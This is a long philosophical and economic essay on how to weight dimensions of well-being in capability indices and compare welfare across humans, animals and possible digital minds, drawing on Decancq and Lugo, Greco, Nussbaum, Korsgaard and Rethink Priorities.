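One frequency method gives each dimension a weight equal to the share of the population that isn't deprived in it. If more households own refrigerators than tumble dryers, lacking a refrigerator counts for more. The idea is that people are more bothered by going without something when most others have it. The method also has the advantage of giving almost no weight to rare luxuries, such as caviar for breakfast.

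Weighting each capability by the share of individuals who have it goes badly wrong on a farm with four people and 10,000 hens. If all the hens can dust-bathe and only the people can read, dust-bathing gets a weight of 0.9996 and reading gets 0.0004. Suppose the farmer then moves every hen to a bare cage, where none can dust-bathe. The weight on dust-bathing falls to zero, so the index leaves out a loss that every hen has suffered.

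The most common statistical method is principal component analysis, which sets the weights so that the weighted total captures as much of the variation in the data as possible. Researchers often use it to avoid counting the same thing twice when several survey questions have similar answers. But it gives little weight to a dimension only weakly related to the others, and Decancq and Lugo point out that such dimensions are a good reason to measure well-being in several ways. They quote the economist Andrea Brandolini's warning about "entrusting a mathematical algorithm with a fundamentally normative task".

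Across species, the method may not measure well-being at all. Suppose ten people each score 8 for reading and 0 for dust-bathing, while ten hens score the reverse. All the variation is between the two species, so the analysis produces a scale of reading minus dust-bathing. One dimension gets a negative weight, as if having more of it made a life worse. The mathematics doesn't determine which one, because reversing all the signs captures the variation equally well. The researcher would have to decide whether the human end or the hen end of the scale was the good one.

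The third data-driven method gives each individual the weights that make its own total as high as possible, so nobody can complain that someone else's priorities lowered their score. But as Decancq and Lugo note, the dimension on which an individual does best may be the easiest to achieve, not the one it values most. A crowded broiler chicken might score 9 out of 10 for nourishment and 1 each for movement and company. If all the weight can go on nourishment, its total is 9. If each dimension must get a weight of at least 0.2, the total falls to 5.8, so the result depends heavily on a minimum the researcher chose.

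### Equal weights, experts and prices

Most indices use equal weights or weights the researcher simply picked. Some researchers choose equal weights because they think the dimensions matter equally, and others because they don't know how else to choose. The economists Shyamal Chowdhury and Lyn Squire described equal weighting as "obviously convenient but also universally considered to be wrong". Yet when they asked development researchers around the world to weight the components of the Human Development Index, the average weights did not differ significantly from equal weights.

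If every item on a list gets equal weight, how much each one gets depends on how finely we divide the list. If the list for a farm contains nourishment, dust-bathing and culture, each gets a third of the weight. If we split culture into reading, music and conversation, those three human activities together get three-fifths and dust-bathing gets one-fifth. Equal weighting is therefore not neutral between dimensions, because choosing how many to list affects how much weight each kind of activity gets.

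Expert panels avoid relying on one researcher's opinion. In one method, each expert divides a fixed number of points among the dimensions, giving more to those that seem more important. A European index of active citizenship used the median answers from 27 experts who did this. Decancq and Lugo's main concern is that a panel can be biased, uninformed or unlike the population whose lives it is weighing. A panel judging hens would certainly be unlike them, and knowing how hens behave doesn't tell animal scientists how much weight dust-bathing should get relative to reading.

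Prices are even less suitable. Foster and Sen considered market prices inappropriate for comparing well-being even among people, because prices aren't meant for that. Hens can't buy anything, so the extra money shoppers will pay for eggs from hens with room to dust-bathe shows only how much the shoppers care.

### How much the method mattered in Malawi

Greco (2016), in *Setting the Weights*, compared four weighting methods on the same data. She built an index of women's capabilities for Mchinji District in rural Malawi. Women in focus groups described a good life, and their answers gave her six dimensions: physical strength, inner well-being, household well-being, community relations, economic security and happiness. Fieldworkers then interviewed 258 women from a random sample of 345 who had given birth in the previous year.

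Greco weighted the six dimensions equally in the first index. For the second, the focus groups discussed how important each dimension was and scored it with up to ten beans. For the third, each woman in the survey ranked the dimensions by importance. The fourth used principal component analysis. Greco divided the women into fifths, from worst off to best off, and checked how many stayed in the same fifth when the weights changed.

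| Source of weights | What got the highest weight | Women in the same fifth as under equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Focus groups | Physical strength | 100% |
| Survey ranking | Physical strength | 73% |
| Principal component analysis | Being able to cope with shocks | 55% |

Most of the women were very poor subsistence farmers, but in focus groups they gave economic security the lowest of the six weights. Principal component analysis gave its highest weight to coping with shocks, which is part of economic security.

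The choice of method also changed who counted as deprived, which Greco defined as scoring below 60 per cent of the median. Principal component analysis missed 44 per cent of the women who were deprived under equal weights, even though the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.90. Closely correlated indices can therefore still identify different people as needing help.

Greco concludes that equal weights may be a good substitute for people's own values when time and money are short, since they matched the focus groups so well. But they matched partly because giving more beans to one dimension didn't mean giving fewer to another, so a group could give ten beans to every dimension, and some did. The resulting weights ran only from 0.84 to 0.95, which gives each dimension between 15.5 and 17.5 per cent of the total, compared with 16.7 per cent under equal weights. In the survey, women had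 to rank the dimensions, and physical strength got nearly six times the weight of happiness. Women found the ranking difficult, and it forces a gap between two dimensions even if someone thinks they matter equally. Neither exercise measured how much of one thing a woman would give up for another, which is what a weight is supposed to express.

The women in the study were all human, lived in the same district and could function on the same dimensions, so weights should matter even more when comparing different kinds of mind. Decancq and Lugo note that exact weights matter less as the correlation between dimensions rises, but strong positive correlations are as hard to count on here as they were for dominance.

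### How rescaling changes the weights

Researchers measure income in dollars and health in years, so they usually rescale scores before adding them up. This rescaling, called normalisation, changes how much each dimension counts, even though it looks like a technical step that comes before the weighting.

Suppose a human, H, and a digital mind, D, both have company and learn things. H scores 8 for company and 3 for learning, and D scores 4 and 9. We give the two dimensions equal weights and divide each score by the highest score any being has achieved on that dimension, which is 10 in both cases. Then a developer creates a new kind of mind that scores 30 for learning.

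| Highest learning score | H's total | D's total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35 |

D was better off than H before the new mind existed. Now H is better off than D, although neither life has changed and the official weights are still equal.

Dividing a score by a maximum has the same effect as dividing its weight by that maximum. If M is the highest learning score, H's lead over D is 0.5 × 4/10 − 0.5 × 6/M, or 0.2 − 3/M. The two tie when M is 15, and H is ahead when M is higher. One unit of company counted as much as one unit of learning at first, but it counts as much as three units of learning when M reaches 30.

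Decancq and Lugo show that when an index adds up weighted scores, the amount of one dimension that makes up for losing a unit of another depends on the ratio of their weights multiplied by the ratio of the slopes of their rescaling functions. The weights alone give the trade-off only if the slopes are the same. The Human Development Index, for example, weighted its three dimensions equally but used the logarithm of income, which is steep at low incomes and flatter at high ones. Decancq and Lugo calculate that it implicitly valued an extra year of life at nearly $7,000 in Belgium and $300 in Côte d'Ivoire, figures that few people would have chosen if asked directly.

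Fixing the maximum in advance would stop new minds from changing old comparisons, but whoever fixes it is choosing the weights, because a maximum of 10 favours D and a maximum of 30 favours H. Dividing each being's score by the maximum for its own kind would also affect the weights and would need its own justification.

### Using each being's own trade-offs

A being's own choices are a more promising source of weights. We can ask Anna how much company she would give up for an extra hour of reading, and we can see how heavy a door a hen will push to reach a dust bath or another hen. We can learn from these choices how much each dimension matters within one life. To compare Anna with the hen, we also need to connect the two sets of trade-offs.

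One way is to connect them through a dimension that Anna and the hen share. Suppose we have a common scale for company and another for nourishment, and tests give these invented results.

| Value of one unit, measured in company | Anna | Hen |
|---|---|---|
| Nourishment | 2 | 0.5 |
| Reading | 3 | – |
| Dust-bathing | – | 2 |

If a unit of company is worth the same in both lives, a unit of dust-bathing is worth two-thirds as much as a unit of reading. But we could equally well assume that a unit of nourishment is worth the same in both. A unit of reading is worth 1.5 units of nourishment to Anna, and a unit of dust-bathing is worth 4 to the hen, so dust-bathing would then be worth nearly three times as much as reading. We can't determine from their choices which shared dimension to use. The two answers would agree only if Anna and the hen traded nourishment against company at the same rate.

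Hedonic weights come from surveys in which people rate their satisfaction with life. Researchers calculate how much satisfaction tends to rise with each dimension, such as health, and give larger weights to dimensions that predict satisfaction more strongly. The philosopher and economist Erik Schokkaert, whose version Decancq and Lugo describe, ignores individual quirks of temperament, so that a cheerful person in bad housing doesn't count as well housed. To use these weights to compare a hen and a person, we would first need a satisfaction score that meant the same thing for both. If we had one, we could compare their satisfaction directly, and the main remaining use for the weights would be to correct for quirks of temperament.

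### Which being would you rather be?

*Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* asks how preferences, which rank outcomes for one individual, could ever show which of two individuals is better off.

Serge-Christophe Kolm's answer, which Rawls rejected, was to include the person in the options we rank. Kolm argued that everyone has fundamentally the same tastes. If two people seem to want different things, something must cause the difference, such as their upbringing or health, and we can treat that cause as part of the options instead of part of their preferences. The question "Is reading better than company?" then becomes "Is it better to be a person with this upbringing who reads, or a person with that upbringing who sees friends?" Kolm thought that once the options include everything that makes people differ, everyone must rank them the same way. He called this shared ranking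 a fundamental preference.

Arrow wrote the idea as w = u(x, y), where x describes someone's circumstances, y describes their abilities, aims and tastes, and w is how well off they are. If we knew u, we could calculate the weights. The weight of reading for a being with features y would be how much u rises when that being reads a little more. The weights could differ between a dog and a cat without creating a cycle, because u ranks every combination of being and circumstances in a single order. But by Pattanaik and Xu's theorem, a continuous ranking of this kind must sometimes violate dominance between beings whose values differ.

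Kolm thought that we could sometimes, though not always, tell who was better off, and that it was absurd to deny this. A prisoner in Auschwitz in 1943 was clearly less happy than a surfer on a beach in Malibu. Some comparisons between species may be as clear, such as one between a contented person and a pig with a broken leg in a slaughterhouse. For these comparisons, we only need to know that u ranks one extreme case above another.

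The method is much harder to use for less extreme cases. Kolm himself saw that asking people whom they would rather be can give the wrong answer. If Anna says she would rather be Ben than a bat, her answer reflects her own tastes, but we need to know how good it is for Ben to be Ben and for the bat to be a bat. The philosopher Thomas Nagel pointed out in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that imagining yourself hanging upside down in an attic tells you only what it would be like for you to behave as a bat does.

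We can always reach agreement by moving every difference between the beings into the description of each life, but then there may be nothing left to rank the lives by. Someone with no tastes or aims has no reason to prefer Anna's life to the bat's. Kolm called what remains "human nature", which gives the ranking some content if all the beings are human. People and bats may also share a dislike of pain and hunger. But a digital mind might share neither, and then the common nature would contain too little to supply any weights.

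Rawls (1982), in *Unité sociale et biens premiers*, rejected the use of a shared ranking. He argued that people who shared one would be "bare persons", ready to give up any belief, loyalty or attachment if becoming someone else would give them a more satisfying life. He thought that real people identify with their aims, so a devout person doesn't regard her faith as something to exchange for a more satisfying life. This objection may not apply to a hen, which presumably has no convictions. It could apply to a digital mind with long-term projects, particularly if its developer could rewrite those projects overnight to make it easier to satisfy.

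Rawls's own comparisons leave out people's aims and tastes. He assumes all citizens have at least the capacities they need to cooperate with one another over a lifetime, and asks what they require as cooperating citizens. This gives him a common basis for comparing citizens who disagree about how to live. But it gives no weights for hens, which don't cooperate with us in this sense, and it would cover digital minds only if they became something like fellow citizens.

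### Who takes part in choosing?

Sen would settle the weights through public discussion rather than a simple poll, because people may change their minds when they have to defend their priorities to others. In a passage that Greco quotes, he wrote, "We cannot, in general, take preferences as given independently of public discussion." Crocker (2006), in *Sen and Deliberative Democracy*, argues that Sen's approach requires deliberative democracy of this kind, and that free and fair elections alone are not enough.

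Public discussion brings out information and exposes prejudice, and it also gives people a say in the standards that others will apply to them. Discussion can still do the first of these for hens, even though they can't speak. A farmer who claims that hens don't care about dust-bathing may have to answer someone who has watched them work for the chance to do it. But discussion can't give hens a say in the standards, because they can neither accept the outcome nor object to it.

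Societies already let others speak for infants and for people with severe cognitive disabilities. We could appoint representatives for animals in the same way, and require them to argue from evidence about the animals' choices and health. But representatives of infants were once infants themselves, and most infants will one day be able to say whether their representatives served them well. Someone who speaks for octopuses has neither advantage, and may argue for what a person would want in an octopus's body rather than what an octopus wants.

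A digital mind could presumably speak, but a developer would have trained it to say what it says. Research on existing language models gives reason for caution about self-reports, whether or not any of these systems has a welfare to report on. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic planted known concepts in models' internal activity and asked whether they noticed anything. The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald tested 21 models and found no evidence that a model's answers about language matched its own internal probabilities better than they matched those of a very similar model. So some self-reports may respond to what is happening inside a system,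 but not reliably, and neither experiment tested reports of how much one good matters relative to another. If a digital mind told us that a unit of companionship was worth two units of learning, we could reword the question to see whether the ratio changed, or compare the answer with the system's choices. But a developer could train a system to answer and choose consistently, so passing these tests would not show that the ratio reflected anything good or bad for it.

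Even if every representative is honest, discussion is biased towards beings whose interests are easy to put into words. Anna can explain what she gets from a novel, and a digital mind trained on novels could probably explain it better. Nobody can explain what a bat gets from echolocation, so a panel could easily give echolocation too little weight unintentionally.

### Break-even weights and the charge of arbitrariness

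We can also publish a break-even value, as we could for Carla and Dev, when one being has an exclusive dimension. Suppose a human leads a digital mind by 3 units on company, a dimension they share, and the digital mind scores 6 on its exclusive dimension. If company has weight s and the exclusive dimension has weight e, the digital mind is better off only if 6e > 3s, so a unit of its exclusive dimension must count for more than half a unit of company.

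The break-even weight is the human's lead on the shared dimension divided by the digital mind's score on the exclusive dimension, so it is only as reliable as those numbers. If the digital mind's score might be anywhere from 3 to 12, the break-even weight could range from 1 down to 0.25. Like minimum weights, it also depends on the units.

If the human has an exclusive dimension too, a single number is no longer enough. Suppose the human also scores 5 for reading, which the digital mind can't do. The break-even weight now depends on the weight given to reading.

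| Weight of a unit of reading, relative to company | The digital mind is better off only if a unit of its exclusive dimension counts for more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.17 |

Someone who thinks reading matters twice as much as company can therefore rank the digital mind first only if they think its exclusive dimension matters more than twice as much as company. Readers can find their own view in the table and see what it implies.

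Critics can still object, with reason, that any choice of weights is arbitrary. Decancq and Lugo cite a study of living conditions in 329 US metropolitan areas, which found that 134 could rank first under some set of weights, 150 could rank last, and 59 could rank either first or last. An analyst who wanted a particular city, or a particular species, to come first could often find weights that produced that result.

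Every method of choosing weights involves a decision. Someone has to decide to weight the dimensions equally, and also how many dimensions there are. A researcher who uses principal component analysis has decided to treat variation as a measure of importance. When these decisions are made openly, others can dispute them. Sen and the economist Sudhir Anand argued that the judgements behind a set of weights should be clear enough for the public to examine. The OECD's Better Life Index goes further by letting visitors to its website set their own weights and see how the ranking of countries changes.

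The most useful things to publish are the trade-offs that result from the weights and the rescaling together. In an earlier version of their survey, Decancq and Lugo ask that weights be explicit, be set with these trade-offs in view, and respect people's preferences. A weight of 0.02 for dust-bathing means little to most readers, but they can understand and question the implication that a lifetime of dust-bathing for a thousand hens is worth less than one person's afternoon with a novel. An exact weight may always be partly arbitrary, because nothing could show that 0.31 is right and 0.32 is wrong, but some weights can still be more defensible than others.

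Openness protects hens less than it protects people, however. The women in Mchinji could have objected if Greco had given physical strength a weight of zero. Hens cannot object to published weights that favour people, and most readers of the index stand to gain from leaving such weights as they are.

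## Can each being be measured against the standard of its own kind?

We need weights to rank a human and a hen together, but we may not need them to tell that a hen's life falls short of what a hen's life should be. Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, builds her account of justice for animals on judgements like this. In her account, each kind of animal has its own list of central capabilities, with a minimum level, or threshold, for each. A hen has enough if it is above every threshold for hens, however its life compares with a person's.

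### Nussbaum's thresholds

Nussbaum first wrote a list of ten capabilities for humans, including life, bodily health, affiliation and play. She argued that a just society brings everyone up to a threshold on all ten. Her book *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) extended the idea to sentient animals. The benchmark for each animal is its species norm, meaning the functionings characteristic of a flourishing life for its kind.

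Nussbaum (2006), in *The Moral Status of Animals*, illustrated the species norm by comparing a child with a mental disability to a chimpanzee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both score 4 for communication, and that the norm is 8 for humans and 4 for chimpanzees. The child is then at half her species' norm, while the chimpanzee meets its own. Nussbaum thinks we owe the child extra help with health and education, but that expensive efforts to teach a chimpanzee language are not a matter of justice. Her reason is that the child cannot choose to live as a happy chimpanzee, so she can flourish only as a human being.

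The philosopher James Rachels held that only an individual's own capacities matter, not its species. Someone who agrees with him could still support most of the help given to a child who has difficulty with speech. She lives among people who talk, so her difficulty may leave her with fewer friends, and that harm depends on her surroundings as much as on her species.

Nussbaum's norm for a species depends on which of its capacities she judges valuable, not simply on how its members behave. Humans are often cruel, but she leaves cruelty off the human list because she sees no value in it. She also sees no value in a tiger's ability to kill small animals as such, though a tiger that can't hunt may suffer from frustration. The Bronx Zoo gave its tiger a large ball on a rope, with a weight and resistance meant to resemble a gazelle's, and the tiger seemed satisfied.

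*Justice for Animals* (2023) keeps the thresholds but changes some of the theory. In 2006 Nussbaum called it a waste and a tragedy when a creature never gets to use a valuable power, even if it doesn't miss what it has never known. The later book ties injustice to what an animal is trying to do, defining it as "significant striving blocked by not just harm but also wrongful thwarting" (quoted in The New Atlantis' *Nature, Toothless and Declawed*). On this definition, a drought that leaves a herd hungry is an injustice only if someone wrongly caused it or neglected to help. *The right to strive in a changing world* (Jamieson 2023) explains that Nussbaum thinks animals hold their rights against humanity as a whole, not against any particular person.

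The two books also differ over killing. According to Cripps (2010), in *Saving the Polar Bear, Saving the World*, the first book ruled out cruel farming and painful slaughter but didn't ask people to give up meat. Davidson, in *Justice for All?*, counts the first book's treatment of painless death among the concessions that make the theory inconsistent. By 2023 Nussbaum thought that death harms an animal if it interrupts the animal's projects, which rules out killing mammals and birds for food. She suspected that fish live in the present, in which case killing them painlessly might be acceptable.

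The 2006 book adapted the ten human headings to animals in general. Nussbaum now wants a separate list for each kind, although she thinks the broad headings apply to most of them. In *Martha Nussbaum's Case for Animal Rights*, she told McCordick that humans and elephants both need affiliation, but an elephant needs a herd that is led by females and that males can wander away from, and a dolphin needs a pod of 35 to 40 others. She proposed in the Los Angeles Times' *Embracing a new philosophy that demands dignity and justice for animals* (2022) that all nations agree on a legally enforceable constitution containing these lists and thresholds.

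Separate lists avoid giving the bat a zero for reading, and they also remove other difficulties with dominance. A tiger with little company and a sheep with a lot can both be above their thresholds. We also don't need a description of company broad enough to put a dolphin's pod and a person's three friends on one scale. And once a being has enough of everything, we can stop weighing its capabilities against one another. If Anna and a bat are both above all their thresholds, the theory doesn't rank them and doesn't need to.

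Measuring each being against the standard of its own kind still requires some comparison between species, because someone has to decide how high each threshold should be. If a committee set the human threshold for movement at a long daily walk and the hen threshold at room to turn around, a caged hen could have "enough" while a person with far more freedom fell short. Research could show that flourishing hens do much more than turn around, but not what fraction of flourishing is enough or whether that fraction should be the same for hens and people.

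### Two beings below different thresholds

Thresholds show who has too little, but they don't determine whom to help first. Nussbaum asks for special attention to the worst off among humans. Anyone who extends that priority to animals has to identify the worst off across species.

Suppose a parrot gets 70 per cent of the parrot norm for company and reaches the norm on everything else. Its owner gets 90 per cent of the human norm for each of health, play and company, and reaches the norm on everything else. For simplicity, each threshold is the norm itself.

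| Rule | Parrot | Owner | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (largest shortfall) | 30 | 10 | Parrot |
| Count (number of shortfalls) | 1 | 3 | Owner |
| Total of all shortfalls | 30 | 30 | Tie |

Economists often measure poverty by raising each poor person's shortfall to a power, α, and adding up the results. We can do the same with the shortfalls in one being's life. If α is 0, we count the shortfalls. If α is 1, we add up their sizes, and higher values give more weight to deep shortfalls. The parrot's total is 0.3^α and the owner's is 3 × 0.1^α, which are equal when α is 1. The owner is worse off for any lower α, and the parrot for any higher one.

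Counting shortfalls ignores how deep they are. If the owner moved abroad and left the parrot with no company at all, the parrot would still have only one shortfall. The count also depends on how capabilities are divided, since merging play and company would cut the owner's count from three to two. But if only the deepest shortfall matters, the owner could fall to 71 per cent of the norm on every human capability and still rank above the parrot.

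The answer also depends on the threshold. If it is 80 per cent of the norm, the owner has no shortfall and both rules favour helping the parrot. If it is 60 per cent, neither the owner nor the parrot has a claim.

We can rank some pairs without choosing between the rules by applying dominance again, this time to shortfalls instead of achievements. From deepest to shallowest, the parrot's shortfalls are (30, 0, 0) and the owner's are (10, 10, 10). If the owner's health fell to 70 per cent of the norm, her shortfalls would be (30, 10, 10). She would then tie with the parrot on depth and be worse off on the other two rules, so nobody could reasonably give the parrot priority based on these numbers.

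Even that ranking assumes that equal percentages are equally serious. An animal may die if it gets only 70 per cent of the water it needs, but may be just a little bored if it gets 70 per cent of the play it needs. Revising a norm can also change the ranking, as a new maximum did for the human and the digital mind. If the parrot scores 7 for company and researchers find that the norm for parrots is 8, not 10, its total shortfall drops from 30 to 12.5, and it goes from tying with its owner to ranking clearly higher.

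### Korsgaard's stronger claim

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, argues that we can judge a life only by the standard of the creature living it. In her view, anything good is good *for* someone, and its value is "tethered" to that creature. Following Aristotle, she thinks that an organism's function is to survive and reproduce, and that a conscious animal's good consists in functioning well as the kind of animal it is. A rabbit can't appreciate music, so music isn't good for it, and its life is no worse without it. On this view, we can say that a rabbit is doing badly for a rabbit, but not that a human life is better than a rabbit's.

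Nussbaum also denies that forms of life have a natural ranking. Her thresholds still allow a rule for comparing one being's shortfalls with another's, but Korsgaard's account casts doubt on any such rule. In *Animal Selves and the Good*, Korsgaard accepts that her view rules out adding up the goods of different creatures. It also rules out saying which of two outcomes is better when each benefits a different creature. On her view, we can call a change an improvement only if it makes nobody worse off, as when a government sends water saved on irrigation to a wetland.

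In *On the Value of People and Animals*, Korsgaard supports this with an argument about compensation. If Anna gives up a small pleasure today for a larger one tomorrow, the larger pleasure compensates her. If she gives it up so that Ben can have a larger pleasure, nobody is compensated, because Anna has only lost and Ben has sacrificed nothing. This is a good reason not to treat Ben's gain as making up for Anna's loss, but it doesn't show that we can't compare their sizes. A broken leg is worse for Ben than a pinprick is for Anna, even though sparing Ben the broken leg wouldn't compensate Anna for the pinprick.

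Death is a harder case. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, Korsgaard points out that a rabbit's life contains "absolutely everything of value" for the rabbit. If we scored each loss as a share of what a life holds for its owner, a rabbit and a person would both lose 100 per cent by dying. Korsgaard concludes only that there is "something imponderable" about comparing the two losses, not that they are equal.

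### Conflicts between kinds

Bringing every animal above its own thresholds may be impossible. Cripps points out that most humans can flourish without preventing others from doing so. A tiger, however, flourishes by killing gazelles. This conflict arises even when both animals are healthy and living normally for their kind, so more resources wouldn't end it.

The political theorist David Schlosberg argues that part of a gazelle's flourishing is to be food for others. Cripps replies that this confuses the individual gazelle with its species. She imagines ten people in a lifeboat that can hold only nine. It is in each person's interest that someone goes overboard, but not in anyone's interest to be that person. Predation may likewise keep a gazelle population healthy without benefiting the one a tiger catches.

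Nussbaum would protect the gazelle from the tiger if we could do so without causing more harm than we prevented. Schlosberg objects that tigers play with balls only when they can't hunt, so a tiger with a ball still falls short of the norm for its species. Korsgaard worries that if we changed tigers so much that they no longer needed to hunt, we would have replaced them with other animals instead of benefiting them.

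Cripps tentatively suggests that justice for wild animals might require only that humans don't undermine their capabilities. We would then have to stop destroying gazelles' habitat, but we wouldn't have to protect gazelles from tigers. That would remove many of the conflicts, though she doubts that the distinction between human and natural harm can be defended. A deer maimed by a car seems to have a claim to a quick death, and a deer maimed and abandoned by a predator suffers just as much.

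Medical research would remain a problem even then, because humans do the harm. People with serious diseases are below the human threshold for health, and finding a treatment may mean pushing laboratory animals below theirs. Cripps sees two consistent answers. We could give animals' claims the same standing as humans' and rule out the experiments, as we would if the subjects were healthy people. Or we could hold that human flourishing matters more. Nussbaum accepts neither and calls the conflict tragic. But we still have to choose in practice, and the answer that permits the research again ranks one kind above another.

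### Who is sentient, and how much is at stake?

Nussbaum extends justice only to sentient beings, so an animal gets a full list of entitlements or none. The evidence is often too weak for such a sharp line. In 2006 she thought crustaceans and molluscs apparently felt no pain. By 2023 she considered octopuses strong candidates for sentience and advised caution about crabs and shrimps. She also thought sharks and rays were probably not sentient, because they seemed to lack the nerve cells that detect injury. But several studies have found that these fish have a type of nerve fibre that carries sharp pain in mammals.

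One response is to multiply each shortfall by the probability that the animal is sentient. If a prawn is at 40 per cent of its norm and has a 30 per cent chance of being sentient, its shortfall of 60 points counts as 18, which is less than the parrot's 30. This makes sense only if a point of shortfall matters equally for prawns and parrots, and separate lists were meant to let us avoid deciding whether it does.

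Scoring each animal against its own norm also hides how much it stands to lose. A mouse and a chimpanzee, each at half of its norm, get the same score, yet many people would think the chimpanzee's situation worse. Nussbaum agrees with Rachels that a creature's complexity affects what can harm it. Denying a rabbit the vote, for example, does not wrong it. A more complex animal can therefore be deprived in more ways. If the chimpanzee's list has twenty items and the mouse's has ten, and both animals are at half of the norm on every item, the chimpanzee has twice as many shortfalls, but the average shortfall is 50 per cent for both. Complexity therefore makes a difference if we count the shortfalls but not if we average them.

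Korsgaard concedes that animals differ in how unified their selves are, and that some things may be both better and worse for those with more unified selves. She suggests that this may explain why we would save a person before another animal, without implying that people are more important. But if things can be better or worse for one kind of creature than for another, measuring each creature against the standard of its own kind leaves out information we need. Researchers try to supply this information by estimating welfare ranges, each the distance between the best and worst a being can fare.

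### Who sets the norm for a manufactured mind?

If a digital mind could have welfare at all, its developer might choose most of what it needed, whereas people didn't choose what wild animals need. Suppose the norm for learning is 10 and a developer's system scores 3, or 30 per cent of the norm. If the developer then declares the system a kind of its own, with a norm of 3, it reaches 100 per cent without any change in its life.

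Breeding can already change what is normal for a kind of animal. Broiler chickens grow so fast that many have trouble walking, which is a serious shortfall by the norm for chickens but might not be one by a norm for modern broilers. A reviewer argued in OpenGlobalRights' *Justice for Animals* that if we can change a species' typical behaviour, it becomes harder to tell harm from a new condition to which the animal should simply adapt. For digital minds, averaging all existing systems of the same model wouldn't help, because the developer decides how many to make and what they are like.

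One reply is that a developer's specification has no more authority than a description of nature. Nussbaum's norm comes from asking which of a creature's powers are worth protecting, and we could ask the same about a digital mind. If a developer built a mind that could form friendships and then kept it isolated, calling isolation normal for that model wouldn't justify the isolation. This reply doesn't apply to a developer who never gives the mind the power to form friendships, since there would be no power to protect.

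Korsgaard's contrast between animals and tools suggests another reply. A whetstone is good for a knife only in that it helps the knife do the job we gave it, because a knife has no point of view. An animal's good is good from the animal's own point of view. If we extend this to a digital mind with a point of view, we could use its developer's purpose to judge whether it was a good product, but not whether its life was good for it. The extension is uncertain, because Korsgaard ties an animal's good to keeping itself alive and reproducing, and a digital mind might do neither. A developer could also shape what the mind cares about, as with the mind that wants fourteen stars.

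We could instead take the norm from whatever the developer started with. If a developer copied Anna's psychology and removed the copy's ability to enjoy company, we might judge the result by the human norm, much as Nussbaum judges the child with a disability. This would stop a developer from escaping the human standard with a small edit. After enough edits, though, the copy would no longer be recognisably human, and it is unclear what would determine when it became a new kind. We would also have no norm for a mind that a developer built from scratch.

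Finally, we could criticise the developer for building such a mind, even if it has no shortfall, instead of one that could learn and have friends. That would have been a different mind, so by Korsgaard's reasoning about altered tigers, building it would not have benefited the simpler one. The criticism has to be that the richer life would have been better than the simpler one, and we can't establish that by measuring each against its own norm.

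## Can animals, humans and AI systems be put on one scale?

If we knew the welfare ranges of two kinds of being, meaning the distance between each kind's best and worst possible states, we could convert how badly off each being is for its kind into a score on a common scale. Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, illustrate this with an elephant whose welfare can range from −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant whose welfare can range from −0.009 to 0.009. If the elephant is 10 per cent as badly off as it could be, its score is 10% × −0.9 = −0.09. If the ant is 50 per cent as badly off as it could be, its score is 50% × −0.009 = −0.0045. The elephant is therefore twenty times worse off, even though the ant is much closer to its own worst state.

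The result depends on the welfare range assigned to each animal. If both ranges ran from −1 to 1, the elephant would score −0.1 and the ant −0.5, so the ant would be five times worse off. To estimate welfare ranges is to try to justify one way of rescaling the scores over another.

### How a welfare range differs from a capability set

A welfare range depends on what a being's nature allows it to feel, so a hen in a bare cage and a hen in a meadow have the same range. Their capability sets are very different, because a capability set depends on what each hen can do in its surroundings. A welfare range also needs a neutral point, where life is neither good nor bad for the being. The 0-to-10 scores for nourishment and company have no neutral point, and a zero for nourishment means starvation.

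Welfare ranges could still help to compare shortfalls. The parrot that fell 30 per cent short of its norm on company tied with its owner, who fell 10 per cent short on each of three capabilities. If a parrot's welfare range were a third of a human's, the parrot's total would shrink from 30 to 10 and the owner would be worse off. But this calculation assumes that a being that falls 30 per cent short on a functioning loses 30 per cent of some fixed part of its welfare range, which we can't infer from its welfare range or its species norm.

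### How Rethink Priorities estimated the ranges

The most detailed estimates come from the Moral Weight Project, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It covered eleven farmed species, from pigs to silkworms, and made two large assumptions. One is hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. The other is that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. A being's welfare range then depends on how intense its pleasures and pains can be.

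Nobody can measure that intensity directly, so the researchers started from theories about what pleasure and pain are for. Some theories hold that these feelings mark things as good or bad, others that they help an animal learn or choose between different kinds of options. The researchers listed traits that should vary with those functions, such as parental care, having a concept of oneself, and reversal learning, which is the ability to drop a behaviour that used to bring a reward and switch to another. They then searched the literature for evidence of each trait in each species. *The Welfare Range Table* reports the results for more than 90 traits. It has many blanks, and evidence that an animal lacks a trait is rare.

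Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* explains how the project turned this evidence into numbers. Reviewers gave each trait a verdict that stood for a band of probabilities. "Likely yes" meant 75 to 100 per cent, for example, and "lean no" meant 25 to 50 per cent. "Unknown" counted as zero. A computer picked a probability from the band, used it to determine whether the animal had the trait, and repeated this 10,000 times. The researchers gave traits they were confident about five times the weight of the rest, then divided the animal's total by the human total, assuming that humans have every trait.

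In an invented example, the list has four trusted traits worth 5 points each and ten others worth 1 point each. A human has all of them and scores 30. An animal with three of each kind scores 18, so its range is 18/30, or 0.6, of a human's. If every trait counted equally, it would be 6/14, or about 0.43. Some of the project's models also transformed the totals, for example by cubing them, which would turn 0.6 into 0.22. If the animal has the fourth trusted trait but nobody has looked for it, the first calculation should have given 23/30, or 0.77.

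The project combined eight models of this kind with a ninth that used only the number of neurons. It also allowed for the chance that some animals experience time faster than we do, based on how fast a light must flicker before it looks steady to them. Finally, it multiplied each range by the probability that the animal is sentient. The table gives some of the results from *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer, 2023), with Duffy's median probabilities of sentience. A human's range is 1.

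| Species | Median range | 5th to 95th percentile | Probability of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 | 0.97 |
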